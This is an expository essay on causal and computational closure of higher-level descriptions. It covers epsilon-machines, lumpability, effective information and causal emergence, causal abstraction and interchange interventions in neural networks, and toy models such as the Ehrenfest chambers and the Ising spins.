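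An automaton with a red and a green button can use four states to keep track of whether the number of presses on each is odd or even. Nobody presses both at once. If the input shows only whether someone pressed a button, and not which one, the automaton can no longer keep track of its four states. But we can merge the states in which the total number of presses is even, and likewise those in which it is odd. Every press then switches between the two merged states, and the absence of a press changes nothing. The result is a smaller automaton that keeps track of whether the total is odd or even. Rosas and colleagues call a pair of coarse-grainings, one of the inputs and one of the states, computationally closed when together they give a deterministic automaton.

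Applied to levels, the condition says that there is a coarse-graining f* that turns the lower level's causal states, E, into the higher level's causal states, E′. We can draw it as a square:

```
   X  ------ f ------>  Z
   |                    |
   | build              | build
   | machine            | machine
   v                    v
   E  ------ f* ----->  E′
```

One route from X to E′ coarse-grains the data and then builds a machine from the result, while the other builds the detailed machine first and then merges its states. If both routes produce the same machine, the diagram commutes. The higher level then performs part of the lower level's computation, and the simpler machine can be found by merging states of the detailed one.

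Sometimes merging states of the lower level's machine cannot produce the higher level's machine. Rosas and colleagues describe a three-state chain for which this happens, and the following numbers fit their description. From a or b, the chain goes to a with probability 0.5, to b with 0.25 and to c with 0.25. From c, it goes to a with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays at c. Because a and b have the same probabilities for the next step, the lower level's machine has only two states. Now let the higher level record only whether the chain is at a, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. After a 1, the chance of another 1 is 0.5. After one 0 it is 0.35, after two 0.26, after three 0.22 and after four 0.21, and it keeps falling toward 0.2 without reaching it, because a longer run of 0s makes it more likely that the chain is at c. Each length of run gives a different forecast, so the higher level's machine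 needs infinitely many states, even though it records less detail.

The second theorem rules this out for closed levels by showing that if Z groups the present states of X and is causally closed, it is also computationally closed. Two lower-level histories in the same causal state of X give the same probabilities for X's future. Z's future is X's future passed through f, so the two histories also give the same probabilities for Z's future. Each state of the upsilon-machine is therefore a group of X's causal states. Because Z is causally closed, its upsilon-machine matches its epsilon-machine, so the states of the epsilon-machine are also groups of X's causal states.

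The converse fails, as the covered-coin chain shows. States 1 and 3 of that chain lead to the same forecasts, and so do states 2 and 4, so the lower level's machine has two states. Merging those two gives the one-state machine for the visible sides. The diagram therefore commutes, yet the higher level leaks 1 bit per step. Any level that looks like pure chance passes the computational test, because a one-state machine is a coarse-graining of every machine.

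The restriction to present states matters as well. Rosas and colleagues illustrate it with a higher level that shows the lower level's state one step late. This example fails if the lower level has any randomness, because the higher level then leaks, since a lower-level forecaster has already seen the value that is about to appear. The example works if the lower level is tosses of a fair coin and the higher level shows the latest toss together with the one before it. This level is closed, since its record contains every toss. Its machine needs two states, because the latest toss will be half of the next pair. The machine for the coin itself has only one state, and merging can't turn one state into two, so the second state comes from the way we recorded the tosses.

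### Grouping causal states

The third theorem connects closed levels to strongly lumpable groupings of the states of the lower level's epsilon-machine, not of the lower level's own states. A grouping is strongly lumpable if all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given group.

This is because a level can be closed without being a lumpable grouping of the lower level's own states, as in the chain that cycles from a to b to c. Rosas and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using causal states, which always form a Markov chain, even when the process has a long memory.

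For machines that can get from any state to any other and don't run in a fixed rhythm, the theorem has two directions:

- If a level that groups present states is closed, its causal states are a strongly lumpable grouping of the lower level's causal states.
- If a grouping of the lower level's causal states is strongly lumpable, the level that records the current group is closed.

To prove the first direction, Rosas and colleagues use the fact that E′ and the next symbol of Z together determine the next E′. If a level is closed, then once E′ is known, the lower level's causal state adds no information about the next symbol. It therefore adds none about the next E′, which is what strong lumpability requires. For the other direction, if every causal state in a group has the same chances of moving to each group, knowing which of those states the system is in cannot improve a forecast of future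 groups.

The guarantee covers only the level that records the groups, not every level with the same machine. For example, a single state describes the covered coin's sides on show, and merging everything into one state is always a strongly lumpable grouping. The level that records this one group is constant, so it is closed, but the sides on show are not closed. Groupings that are only weakly lumpable give levels that are computationally closed but may leak.

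### The lattice of levels and closed levels that compute nothing

A system has many possible higher levels because its states can be grouped in many ways. Three states can be grouped in 5 ways and ten in 115,975. Jansma and Hoel's *Engineering Emergence* (2025) draws all 52 groupings for a system of five states. Ordered by coarseness, the groupings form a lattice, which means that any two have a finest grouping at least as coarse as both and a coarsest grouping at least as fine as both. The finest grouping of all is the lower level itself, and the coarsest is the constant level, which merges every state into one.

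The closed levels form a smaller lattice inside this one. Their epsilon-machines form a third lattice, which can be smaller still because different levels may have the same machine. For example, if a system contains two displays that always change in step, each display is a closed level, but both carry out the same computation. Rosas and colleagues propose this third lattice as the blueprint of what a system computes and at which level.

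The three-state chain shows that closure tells us little about computation. In every row of the following table, the chance of moving to c is 0.3 from both a and b, so the level that merges a and b is closed. The last two columns give how many bits the past provides about the future, which Rosas and colleagues use to measure how much information a level processes.

| From a, to a / b / c | From b | From c | Causal states, lower and higher | Bits, lower level | Bits, higher level |
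| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 / 0 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 3 and 2 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.3 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 2 and 2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 / 0 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.3 | 3 and 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.3 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.3 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the higher level carries out its own computation, which is simpler than the lower level's. The whole system processes 0.47 bits, of which 0.07 belong to the higher level and 0.40 concern the difference between a and b. In the next row, both levels carry out the same computation, and the higher level is only a more compact description of it.

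In the third row the higher level is closed but computes nothing. Its record is a series of flips of a biased coin that shows 1 three times in ten, even though the system beneath it is active. The same is true of a random component that sits beside a working system. If X consists of a calculator and a die that someone keeps rolling, the die is a closed level. Its epsilon-machine has one state, like that of the constant level, so both have the same place in the lattice of machines. Closure alone would not distinguish the die from a level that computes something.

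### Closed levels from symmetry

The theorems say when a level is closed but not why a system should have such levels. Rosas, who traces closed levels to symmetries, proved the link for Markov chains. If g is an operation on the states, the symmetry condition is

p(g·x′ | g·x) = p(x′ | x) for every operation g.

Merging the states that the operations turn into one another gives a closed level, because each operation g only shuffles states within their merged group. The total probability of moving into any given group is therefore the same from x as from g·x, which is the condition for strong lumpability.

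Rosas's simplest example is a chain of six states with the symmetries of a triangle. We can picture it as a triangular card that fits into a triangular hole in six ways, three with each face up. The corners are numbered 1, 2 and 3 on both faces. On each turn, someone leaves the card alone, rotates it clockwise by a third of a turn or flips it over from left to right, with fixed probabilities. These probabilities don't depend on the numbers, so all six ways of renumbering the corners, including the one that changes nothing, leave the rules unchanged.

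Each subgroup of the renumberings, meaning a set that is complete in itself, gives a closed level. If we allow 2 and 3 to be swapped, the level records only where corner 1 is. The other two swaps give the positions of corners 2 and 3. If we allow the renumberings that move every number on to the next corner, the level records only which face is up. Allowing all six leaves a constant, and allowing only the one that changes nothing leaves the full position of the card. Enlarging a subgroup gives a coarser level, so the way the subgroups nest shows how the levels nest. Six states can be grouped in 203 ways, and the symmetries give six closed levels without any search.

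Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary, as Rosas points out. Suppose a chain in state a stays there with probability 0.7, a chain in state b moves to a with probability 0.5 and stays at b with probability 0.2, and both move to c with probability 0.3. The level that merges a and b is closed, but swapping a and b changes the transition probabilities. Rosas also gives a more general theorem with an exact condition. Any grouping can be derived from the set of all shuffles of states within its groups, and the level is closed exactly when the transition probabilities, averaged over those shuffles, are the same from every state in a group. This condition covers every case, but it no longer explains closure by a symmetry of the system. Few systems outside physics and mathematics are likely to have exact symmetries, so symmetry explains closure better in idealised models than in cells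 or brains.

### Is closure enough for software?

Rosas and colleagues say that a system runs software when it has a causally closed higher level. They think closure is certainly necessary for this, and they explore what follows if it is also sufficient. The proposal is attractive because anyone can set the variables of a closed level, as a programmer does, without worrying about how the lower level realises them, and because different lower levels can realise the same machine. They therefore see their account as a precise form of multiple realisability. They do not think it supports substrate independence, because the causal relations at the lower level limit which higher levels can run on it.

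Closure is too weak to be a sufficient condition for computation. Requiring a machine with more than one state rules out constants and noise but still admits many ordinary physical systems. A galaxy's total momentum never changes, so if galaxies can start with different values, each galaxy stores its value forever. Under this theory, that is a computation, the simplest kind of memory, though few people would say that the galaxy is running a program.

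Liu and Zhang also think that tests of consistency between levels are too easy to pass. They further require that a named property of the description improve when we move up a level. But they let each field choose the property, so we can use their test to judge whether a level is better only after deciding what "better" means. In the review *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that the parts lack, and writes that it is unclear how the closures relate to that kind of novelty. The doubt is reasonable, because in a gas whose molecules never interact, the motion of any one molecule is a closed level, yet nothing about it is new.

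Everyday software takes inputs, and one computer can run many programs. An epsilon-machine describes a process with no outside input, and when it is read as an automaton, its "inputs" are the process's own outputs. Barnett and Crutchfield's epsilon-transducer extends the construction to devices that turn one sequence into another, which is closer to what a program does. Rosas and colleagues leave a richer notion of computation, with machines more powerful than automata, to future work. They also remark that a simple division of mind and brain into software and hardware has probably outlived its usefulness.

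If a system has a closed level with a machine of several states, some process in the system follows rules of its own, which a program could reproduce. This doesn't settle whether the process is a computation in any richer sense. Gases have closed levels too, so finding one in a brain would prove little about minds. Showing that a brain has no closed or nearly closed level, other than trivial ones, would be a much more serious result, because the brain would then lack something that a gas can have.

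### Estimating the machines

Either result would require data, and the theory is hard to apply to data. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the main obstacle in large systems is estimating the epsilon-machines, which may be very big. The number of histories to sort grows exponentially with their length. A single on-off signal has about a million possible histories of length 20, and with a hundred such signals most histories will never occur twice in an experiment.

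In practice, researchers group short histories by the short futures that follow them. The method in *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007), for example, finds the two causal states of the Golden Mean process from histories of three symbols and futures of two. That source is easy because only the last symbol matters. With the source that produces 1s in even blocks, a third of all three-symbol histories are 111, which doesn't reveal whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. With ten-symbol histories, only 3% are uninformative. An experimenter who didn't know the rule couldn't tell in advance how long the histories needed to be. A coarser record can also be harder to model than a finer one, as the chain with infinitely many states shows.

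The third theorem offers some help, because algorithms for finding lumpable groupings already exist, including some that tolerate noisy data and approximate lumpability. Rosas and colleagues suggest running them on the causal states. These algorithms can return a level that is closed only because it is pure noise, and researchers have developed procedures to avoid this. All of them still need the lower level's epsilon-machine as a starting point. It is easier to begin with a model whose rules we know, because we can then work out the machines from the transition probabilities instead of estimating them from data.

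## Tests by intervention

If we know a model's rules, we can work out what would happen if someone changed its state. A recording alone isn't enough for this, because it shows only what the system did when nobody interfered. Estimating closure from a recording therefore supports a claim about prediction, but a claim about control needs more support.

### Prediction and control

The economist Clive Granger gave the standard definition of cause in the predictive sense. One variable Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. A higher level has information closure when the lower level does not Granger-cause it. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* that a hidden common cause can make one variable Granger-cause another even when neither affects the other. The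 neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives an example in *a primer on causal emergence*. Sales of swimwear in June might predict sales of air conditioners in July, but a shop that gave away swimwear would not sell more air conditioners.

The same thing can happen to a closed level. Suppose a hidden timer turns lamp A red or green at random each minute, and turns lamp B the same colour a minute later. We record the two colours as the higher level and the temperature of every part of both lamps as the lower level. Lamp A's colour predicts lamp B's next colour perfectly, nothing in the recording predicts lamp A, and the temperatures add no information, so the leak is zero. But if we switch lamp A to red by hand, lamp B will still follow the timer. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the chance that B turns red is 1 given that A is red, but one half given do(A = red).

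As with causal states, Rosas and colleagues take closure to guarantee the results of interventions only if the lower level covers the whole system, meaning that the probabilities describing it stay the same when someone intervenes. Otherwise, they take closure to hold only in Granger's sense. Adding the timer to our recording would not be enough, because the timer and lamp A always agree in an undisturbed recording, however long it is. To learn what happens when they differ, someone has to intervene.

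Controlling a higher level also raises a problem that predicting it does not, because there are usually several ways to set a higher-level value. For example, a chain might cycle from a to b to c and back to a, with a and b both counting as 0 and c as 1. This level is closed because its own past shows whether a 0 is the first or the second of its pair. But when an experimenter sets the level to 0, the next value is 0 if the chain was put in a and 1 if it was put in b. Closure that relies on memory leaves this ambiguity, while strong lumpability removes it because all the states in a group have the same chances of moving to each group.

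### Effective information

Hoel and his colleagues developed a way to score a level by intervening on it. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes the procedure. Put the system into each of its n states equally often, as a randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, and see which state follows. The effective information, or EI, is the mutual information between the state we set and the state that comes next:

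EI = I(state set now; next state), with each state set with probability 1/n.

A switch that always controls its bulb scores 1 bit. If the bulb is off a fifth of the time while the switch is up, the score falls to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 positions that controls a bulb with 256 brightness levels scores 8 bits. Because every state is set equally often, the score depends only on the transition probabilities. By contrast, mutual information measured by observation alone would be zero for a working switch that nobody touched.

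Hoel's main example has four states. The first three mix evenly among themselves, and the fourth stays where it is:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we set each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. After state 1, 2 or 3, three next states are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. After state 4, the next state is certain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the score is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

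If we group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. When we set A and B equally often, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the next value, and knowing which one we set removes it, so the higher level scores 1 bit. Hoel calls this kind of increase causal emergence.

He explains it by comparing the system to a noisy telephone line. A sender who uses all four states tries to send 2 bits per step, so a 12-bit message takes six steps, but the line scrambles the first three states and the message will probably arrive with errors. A sender who uses only A and B needs twelve steps, but the message arrives without errors. On this view, higher levels resemble the codes engineers use to send messages reliably through unreliable channels.

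### The same interventions at both levels

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the comparison uses different interventions at each level. In his example, a system has eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 stays put. Intervening equally on all eight states gives the lower level a score of about 0.54 bits. The higher level puts states 1 to 7 in one group and state 8 in another, and intervening equally on these two groups gives a score of 1 bit. The lower-level interventions, however, set the first group seven times as often as the second.

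We can test the objection on the four-state example by using the higher level's interventions at the lower level too. Setting A and B half the time each means setting states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each and state 4 with probability 1/2. The next state then has the same probabilities, and the uncertainty about it is

3 × 1/6 × log₂ 6 + 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1.29 + 0.50 = 1.79 bits.

The uncertainty that remains once we know the state we set is 1/2 × 1.58 = 0.79 bits. The lower level therefore scores 1.79 − 0.79 = 1 bit, the same as the higher level. If we instead use the lower level's interventions for both levels, the higher level's score drops to the lower level's.

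| Interventions | Lower level, in bits | Higher level, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the four states 1/4 of the time | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A and B 1/2 of the time each | 1 | 1 |
| Hoel's comparison, with a different rule at each level | 0.81 | 1 |

The tie reflects a general rule. When both levels are tested with the same interventions, the lower level always scores at least as high as the higher one, just as a lower-level forecaster always does at least as well as a higher-level one. The lower level can score higher if the states within a group have different effects.

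In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies that using the same interventions at both levels is unfair. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by how many arrangements of atoms realise each. A switch with seven times as many arrangements for "up" as for "down" would score 0.54 bits instead of 1, although it works perfectly. He thinks using the higher level's interventions at the lower level is no better, because it treats the lower level as if it were already grouped.

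The reply gives a good reason not to count atoms when testing a light switch, but no reason to think that the lower level lacks anything. An experimenter who can set all four states can set the fourth state half the time and learn as much as one with two buttons. Hoel's account suggests this reading, since he says that moving to a higher level helps by "warping" the distribution of interventions. The 0.19-bit gain measures how much less an experimenter learns by setting the four states equally often than by using the best distribution.

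*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critical assessment of Hoel's theory, also objects to the equal weighting because it comes from outside the system. It adds that interventions on groups of states are ambiguous. Hoel defines "set A" as an average over setting each state in A, which is harmless in the four-state example because the three grouped states behave identically. When the states in a group behave differently, "set A" mixes different actions, and its average effect may match none of them.

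### Causal Emergence 2.0

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory partly in answer to these criticisms. It starts from two simpler ideas instead of effective information. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes its effect certain, and necessary to the extent that the effect would not occur without it. In Hoel's example, a thermostat reads 20°C. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact positions of all the particles in the room were not, because many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

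Measured with entropy, sufficiency becomes determinism (how little doubt remains about the next state) and necessity becomes specificity (how widely the effects of different states spread out). Hoel scales both from 0 to 1, adds them and subtracts 1. The result equals the effective information divided by the maximum possible for that number of states. In the four-state example, the lower level has 0.81 bits of effective information out of a possible 2, a ratio of 0.41, and the higher level has 1 bit out of a possible 1, a ratio of 1.

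Aaronson's calculation doesn't remove the higher level's advantage in this version. Under the shared interventions of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the lower level conveys 1 bit out of a possible 2, for a score of 0.5, and the higher level still scores 1. Hoel reports that such gains can persist even when both levels use the probabilities with which states naturally occur. But the gain now comes from the division, since both levels convey 1 bit and the higher level does so with two states instead of four. The new score measures how efficiently a description uses its states, which is useful to know, but a higher score still doesn't mean that someone with access to all four states would control the system less well.

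The revision also drops the search for a single best level. Hoel starts at the lower level, groups a few more states at each step, and credits each step with what it adds to the score. In one system of eight states, the score rises from 0.66 to 1 along this path. Another measure, emergent complexity, is the entropy of the gains across the steps. It is 1.67 bits for a system whose gains come mostly from the last step, and 2.07 bits for a similar system with intermediate structure. In the first theory, the lower level could lose its causal role altogether when a higher one scored better. In the revision, each level keeps a share of the causal role, which Hoel offers as an answer to the problem of causal exclusion.

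Closure tests whether the lower level adds anything to what the higher level already provides, while causal emergence tests whether the higher level does better than the lower. A higher-level description can pass either test alone, both, or neither. The third row of the following table shows the four-state example with a small defect, where state 1 jumps to state 4 a tenth of the time and state 4 jumps back to one of the other three a tenth of the time.

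| System | EI, lower level | EI, higher level | Leak per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three mixing states and one fixed | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Two coins, both turned over each turn; count of heads | 2 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Three mixing states with a defect | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Covered coin; side on show | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The count of heads is closed, but it shows no emergence in either version of the theory because the coins are already fully deterministic and no two arrangements lead to the same next arrangement. Grouping the states of the defective chain produces emergence, but the grouped description is not closed because state 1 is the only member of its group that can leave it.

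Hoel argues that checking for closure is not enough, because it shows only that a level is a valid compression, not what the level contributes. This is a fair objection if the aim is to rank levels. But his 2025 method discards levels that fail a consistency test closely related to closure before it scores the rest, so it depends on something like a closure check. Closure is what matters for deciding whether a description can leave out the physical details. A higher score does not mean that the details can be left out, as the defective chain shows.

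### Intervening first or abstracting first

Causal abstraction uses interventions to define when a higher-level description is valid. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces the idea from Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017 through Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern in 2019 to work on neural networks by Atticus Geiger (not the Geiger who worked on lumpability) and colleagues. The central condition, as stated in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), is that intervening on the detailed system and then abstracting the result must give the same outcome as abstracting the system first and then carrying out the corresponding intervention on the simpler one.

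In the game where the player turns both coins over, setting the coins to HH and setting the count to 2 both lead to a count of 0. In the tossing game, "set the count to 1" has no definite result, because HT leads to a toss and TH leads to two heads. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim identify this as a major limitation of most existing definitions of causal abstraction, which fail when one higher-level intervention corresponds to several lower-level interventions with different effects.

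Some lower-level interventions have no higher-level counterpart. Setting only the left coin to heads makes the count 1 or 2, depending on the right coin, so it doesn't fix the count. The definition excludes such interventions. If we allow every intervention that sets the whole state of a Markov chain, and intervening doesn't change the transition probabilities, the condition is again strong lumpability. For Markov chains whose rules we know, causal abstraction and closure therefore agree, except where closure relies on memory.

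Beckers and Halpern also defined a stricter kind, constructive abstraction, for systems with many parts. The higher-level variables must depend on non-overlapping sets of lower-level parts. In a computer, for instance, the values of a and b would have to be stored in different memory cells. This matters when we want to know which algorithm a system runs, because two algorithms can give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

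### Swapping activity inside a network

An interchange intervention tests for those intermediate steps. Suppose we think a network adds 27 and 64 by working out whether to carry a one. We run it on 27 + 64, where the carry is 1, and on 18 + 11, where the carry is 0. We then run the first sum again, but replace the activity where we think the carry is stored with the activity from the second sum. If that place holds the carry, the network should answer 81 instead of 91. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

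*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) shows why accuracy on ordinary images can't replace tests by intervention. The researchers examined 50 networks on 50 images each. Each image shows coloured digits and a pointer to one of them, and the network has to report whether that digit is at least 5. The intended algorithm judges each digit by its shape, but a network might use its colour. The networks stored each judgement as a single bit, so the researchers could run every allowed intervention, including swapping a digit, changing its colour, and overwriting a bit with its value from another image. Accuracy on new ordinary images could not show whether a network used shape or colour. The intended algorithm mispredicted the results of 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

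Most networks don't store each variable in its own units. The activity of a layer with a thousand units is a point in a space with a thousand axes, and a variable may lie along a direction that mixes many units. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes it, the researcher keeps the network fixed and trains a rotation of the axes until swapping values along a few of the new axes produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The method finds variables that no single unit represents, but the researcher adjusts the mapping until the test succeeds.

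### Can any object run any program?

Hilary Putnam had already argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton if we choose the mapping freely. Suppose an automaton goes through the states S, T, S, T. A rock on a windowsill changes slightly all the time, so its physical states at four successive moments, r1, r2, r3 and r4, are all different. If we count r1 and r3 as S and r2 and r4 as T, the rock has gone through S, T, S, T. If this were enough to run a program, having the right program could not be what distinguishes a mind from a rock.

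Chalmers replies that a program also determines what would have happened under other conditions. An automaton that moves from S to T on one input might move from S to U on another, and we can't tell from the list of rock states which state would have been U or what would have led to it. His condition that every physical state of a type must reliably cause one of the next type therefore also applies to states that never occurred. He also requires the components of a complex state to be in different parts of the object, which is similar to constructive abstraction's requirement that the sets of parts not overlap.

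Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, defend a similar answer against a recent version of Putnam's worry, in which one voltage trace counts as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices depending on how we label it. They accept that labels are up to us. We could let a transistor's high voltage stand for "0" instead of "1", but that wouldn't change whether the voltage opens a gate. They therefore distinguish between arbitrary labelling, choosing variables that a theory can justify and experiments can test, and letting the system's own dynamics determine the level of detail. Closure and effective information are two ways of doing the last.

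### Fitting any algorithm to a network

Interchange interventions already test what would have happened otherwise, so they might seem to meet Chalmers's demand. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the swaps alone do not rule out trivial mappings. If the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, every algorithm for a task fits every neural network that meets five conditions:

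- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- Every layer has some activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third conditions. If each input produces a distinct activity pattern in a layer, a complicated enough mapping can contain what amounts to a lookup table. For each of these patterns, the table lists the value of the algorithm's variable and an activity pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires after a swap. The swaps then produce the right outputs because the researcher has put the algorithm into the mapping. The proof shows that such a mapping exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it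 would work on new inputs.

The experiments therefore tested whether such mappings can be learned. One small three-layer network took four short lists of numbers and answered whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. It was more than 99% accurate. The candidate algorithm compares each pair and then compares the two results. With rotations, the swaps worked much less well in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two intermediate results were no longer available there. With a flexible non-linear mapping, they worked almost perfectly in every layer. In an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible mapping still reached more than 80%. Another algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first list, stayed near 50% under every kind of mapping, probably because even the non-linear mapping was too small.

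The result was starker for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family on sentences that introduce two people and then say that one of them gave something to someone. The model has to name the other person. The algorithm's only intermediate variable is whether the giver was the first or the second person named. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters could not do the task, and those with 160 and 410 million could, but the non-linear mapping aligned the algorithm with models of every size. Even on untrained models, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

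The theorem limits what Chalmers's reply can establish on its own. It covers only swaps that use activity some input could produce, which is a weaker requirement than his demand about every state of a given type. But researchers usually run the weaker test, and an untrained network can pass it. Any claim that a system carries out a particular algorithm therefore needs a limit on the mapping as well as evidence from interventions, and we must be able to justify that limit independently of the answer we hope to get.

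Researchers usually restrict the mapping to rotations. With this restriction, alignment improved as the largest Pythia model learned the task, so it tracked the model's ability. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and there is evidence that they store some in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to settle this and point to an older debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable off a network's activity. Researchers in that debate proposed reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, measuring how much a probe could achieve by memorising, and preferring the probe with the shortest description. All three proposals would apply to mappings too, but none of them sets a limit on complexity.

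### A feature that the network doesn't use

Even simple mappings can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a model that has learned to follow singular nouns with "is" and plural nouns with "are". We add one unit that records whether the subject is male or female and connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. We then choose a direction halfway between the new unit and the direction that controls singular and plural verbs. Swapping activity along this direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman changes the gender unit's activity and also pushes the model toward a different verb. The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose verbs, even though the gender unit has no effect on its output.

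A trained model can have the same problem with the carry. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Researchers could not find a carry in it using rotations, but a slightly more flexible mapping, which could also stretch and skew two of the rotated axes, produced effective swaps. In those two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a direction at right angles to it changed the answer by ten. Deleting both dimensions lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model evidently adds without this supposed carry, even though intervening on it can change the answer.

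Deleting a feature is thus a useful extra check on a successful swap, though it isn't conclusive either. Language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so a small loss of accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally use the feature.

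## Model systems in which closure can be calculated

Researchers who study a trained network have to guess where it stores a higher-level variable, and a mapping that is too flexible can mislead them. Some simpler models have rules that fit in a few lines, so we can choose a higher-level quantity, prove whether it is closed, and then change one rule and check whether the proof still holds.

### Molecules in two chambers

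A container has two chambers with a gap between them and holds n molecules, each in the left or right chamber. At each step we pick a molecule at random. It moves to the other chamber with probability q and otherwise stays. This is a version of a model the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest published in 1907. Their version, as *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) describes it, uses balls instead of molecules, and the chosen ball always moves.

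The lower level records where every molecule is, and the higher level records only the number on the left, z. That number falls by one if we pick one of the z molecules on the left and it moves, which has probability qz/n. It rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n and stays the same with probability 1 − q. None of these probabilities depends on which molecules are on the left, so the count is closed. This is an example of the symmetry Rosas describes, because swapping the molecules' labels leaves the rules unchanged.

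Closure makes some otherwise infeasible calculations possible. Rosas imagines an observer who gets a noisy reading of each molecule's position and keeps a probability for every possible arrangement. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about fourteen days to update these probabilities once for 40 molecules, and about forty thousand years for 50. Updating the probabilities of the count takes a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). However, this faster method adds up the readings first, which loses some information. A molecule that has given the reading "left" ten times in a row is almost certainly on the left, but such streaks can't be seen in the totals.

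Now suppose there are only two molecules, A and B, and that A always moves when picked but B moves only half the time. The chance that the left chamber is empty after the next step is 0.5 if only A is on the left, and 0.25 if only B is. The left chamber's count is 1 in both cases, so the count no longer determines this chance and is not closed.

The count's history helps a little in predicting the next count. If the count has just risen from 0 to 1, the molecule on the left is A with probability two thirds, because A moves more readily. Even with the history, the leak is about 0.027 bits per step. This is small compared with the total uncertainty about the next count, which is 1.16 bits for a lower-level forecaster and 1.18 bits for a higher-level one.

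A container with many fast and many slow molecules still has an exactly closed level, made up of one count for each kind. Rosas points out that a hierarchy of such levels lies between the total count and the full arrangement, depending on which molecules we treat as interchangeable. In the container with one molecule of each kind, the two counts give the position of both molecules, so they contain as much detail as the full arrangement.

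### Spins that interact

The molecules in the Ehrenfest model ignore one another. The Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, consists of spins that point up or down and affect each other. At each step we pick a spin at random and calculate Δ, the energy that the system would release if the spin flipped. The spin then flips with probability

(1 + tanh βΔ)/2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and β is larger when the magnet is colder. In a cold magnet, flips that release energy nearly always happen and flips that cost energy almost never do. In a very hot one, every flip has a chance close to one half.

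In a system of four spins, each pair contributes −1 to the energy if its spins point the same way and +1 if they don't. The energy is −6 if all four agree, 0 if one differs from the other three, and 2 if they split evenly. If we pick a spin at random at energy 0, we get the odd one a quarter of the time, and flipping it would bring the energy to −6. Flipping any of the other three would bring it to 2. These probabilities and energies are the same whichever spin is odd and whichever way it points, so the energy is closed.

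Rosas and colleagues derive this result from the assumption that rearranging the spins leaves the energy unchanged. This assumption is enough to make the number of up spins closed, but it doesn't always make the energy closed. Suppose three spins are in an outside magnetic field, and their energy is −M² − 2M, where M is the number of up spins minus the number of down spins. The energy is −3 when two spins are up and one is down, and also when all three are down. From the first arrangement, a single flip can bring the energy to −15, but from the second, every flip brings it to 1. The energy isn't closed, even though rearranging the spins never changes it, because two different counts of up spins have the same energy.

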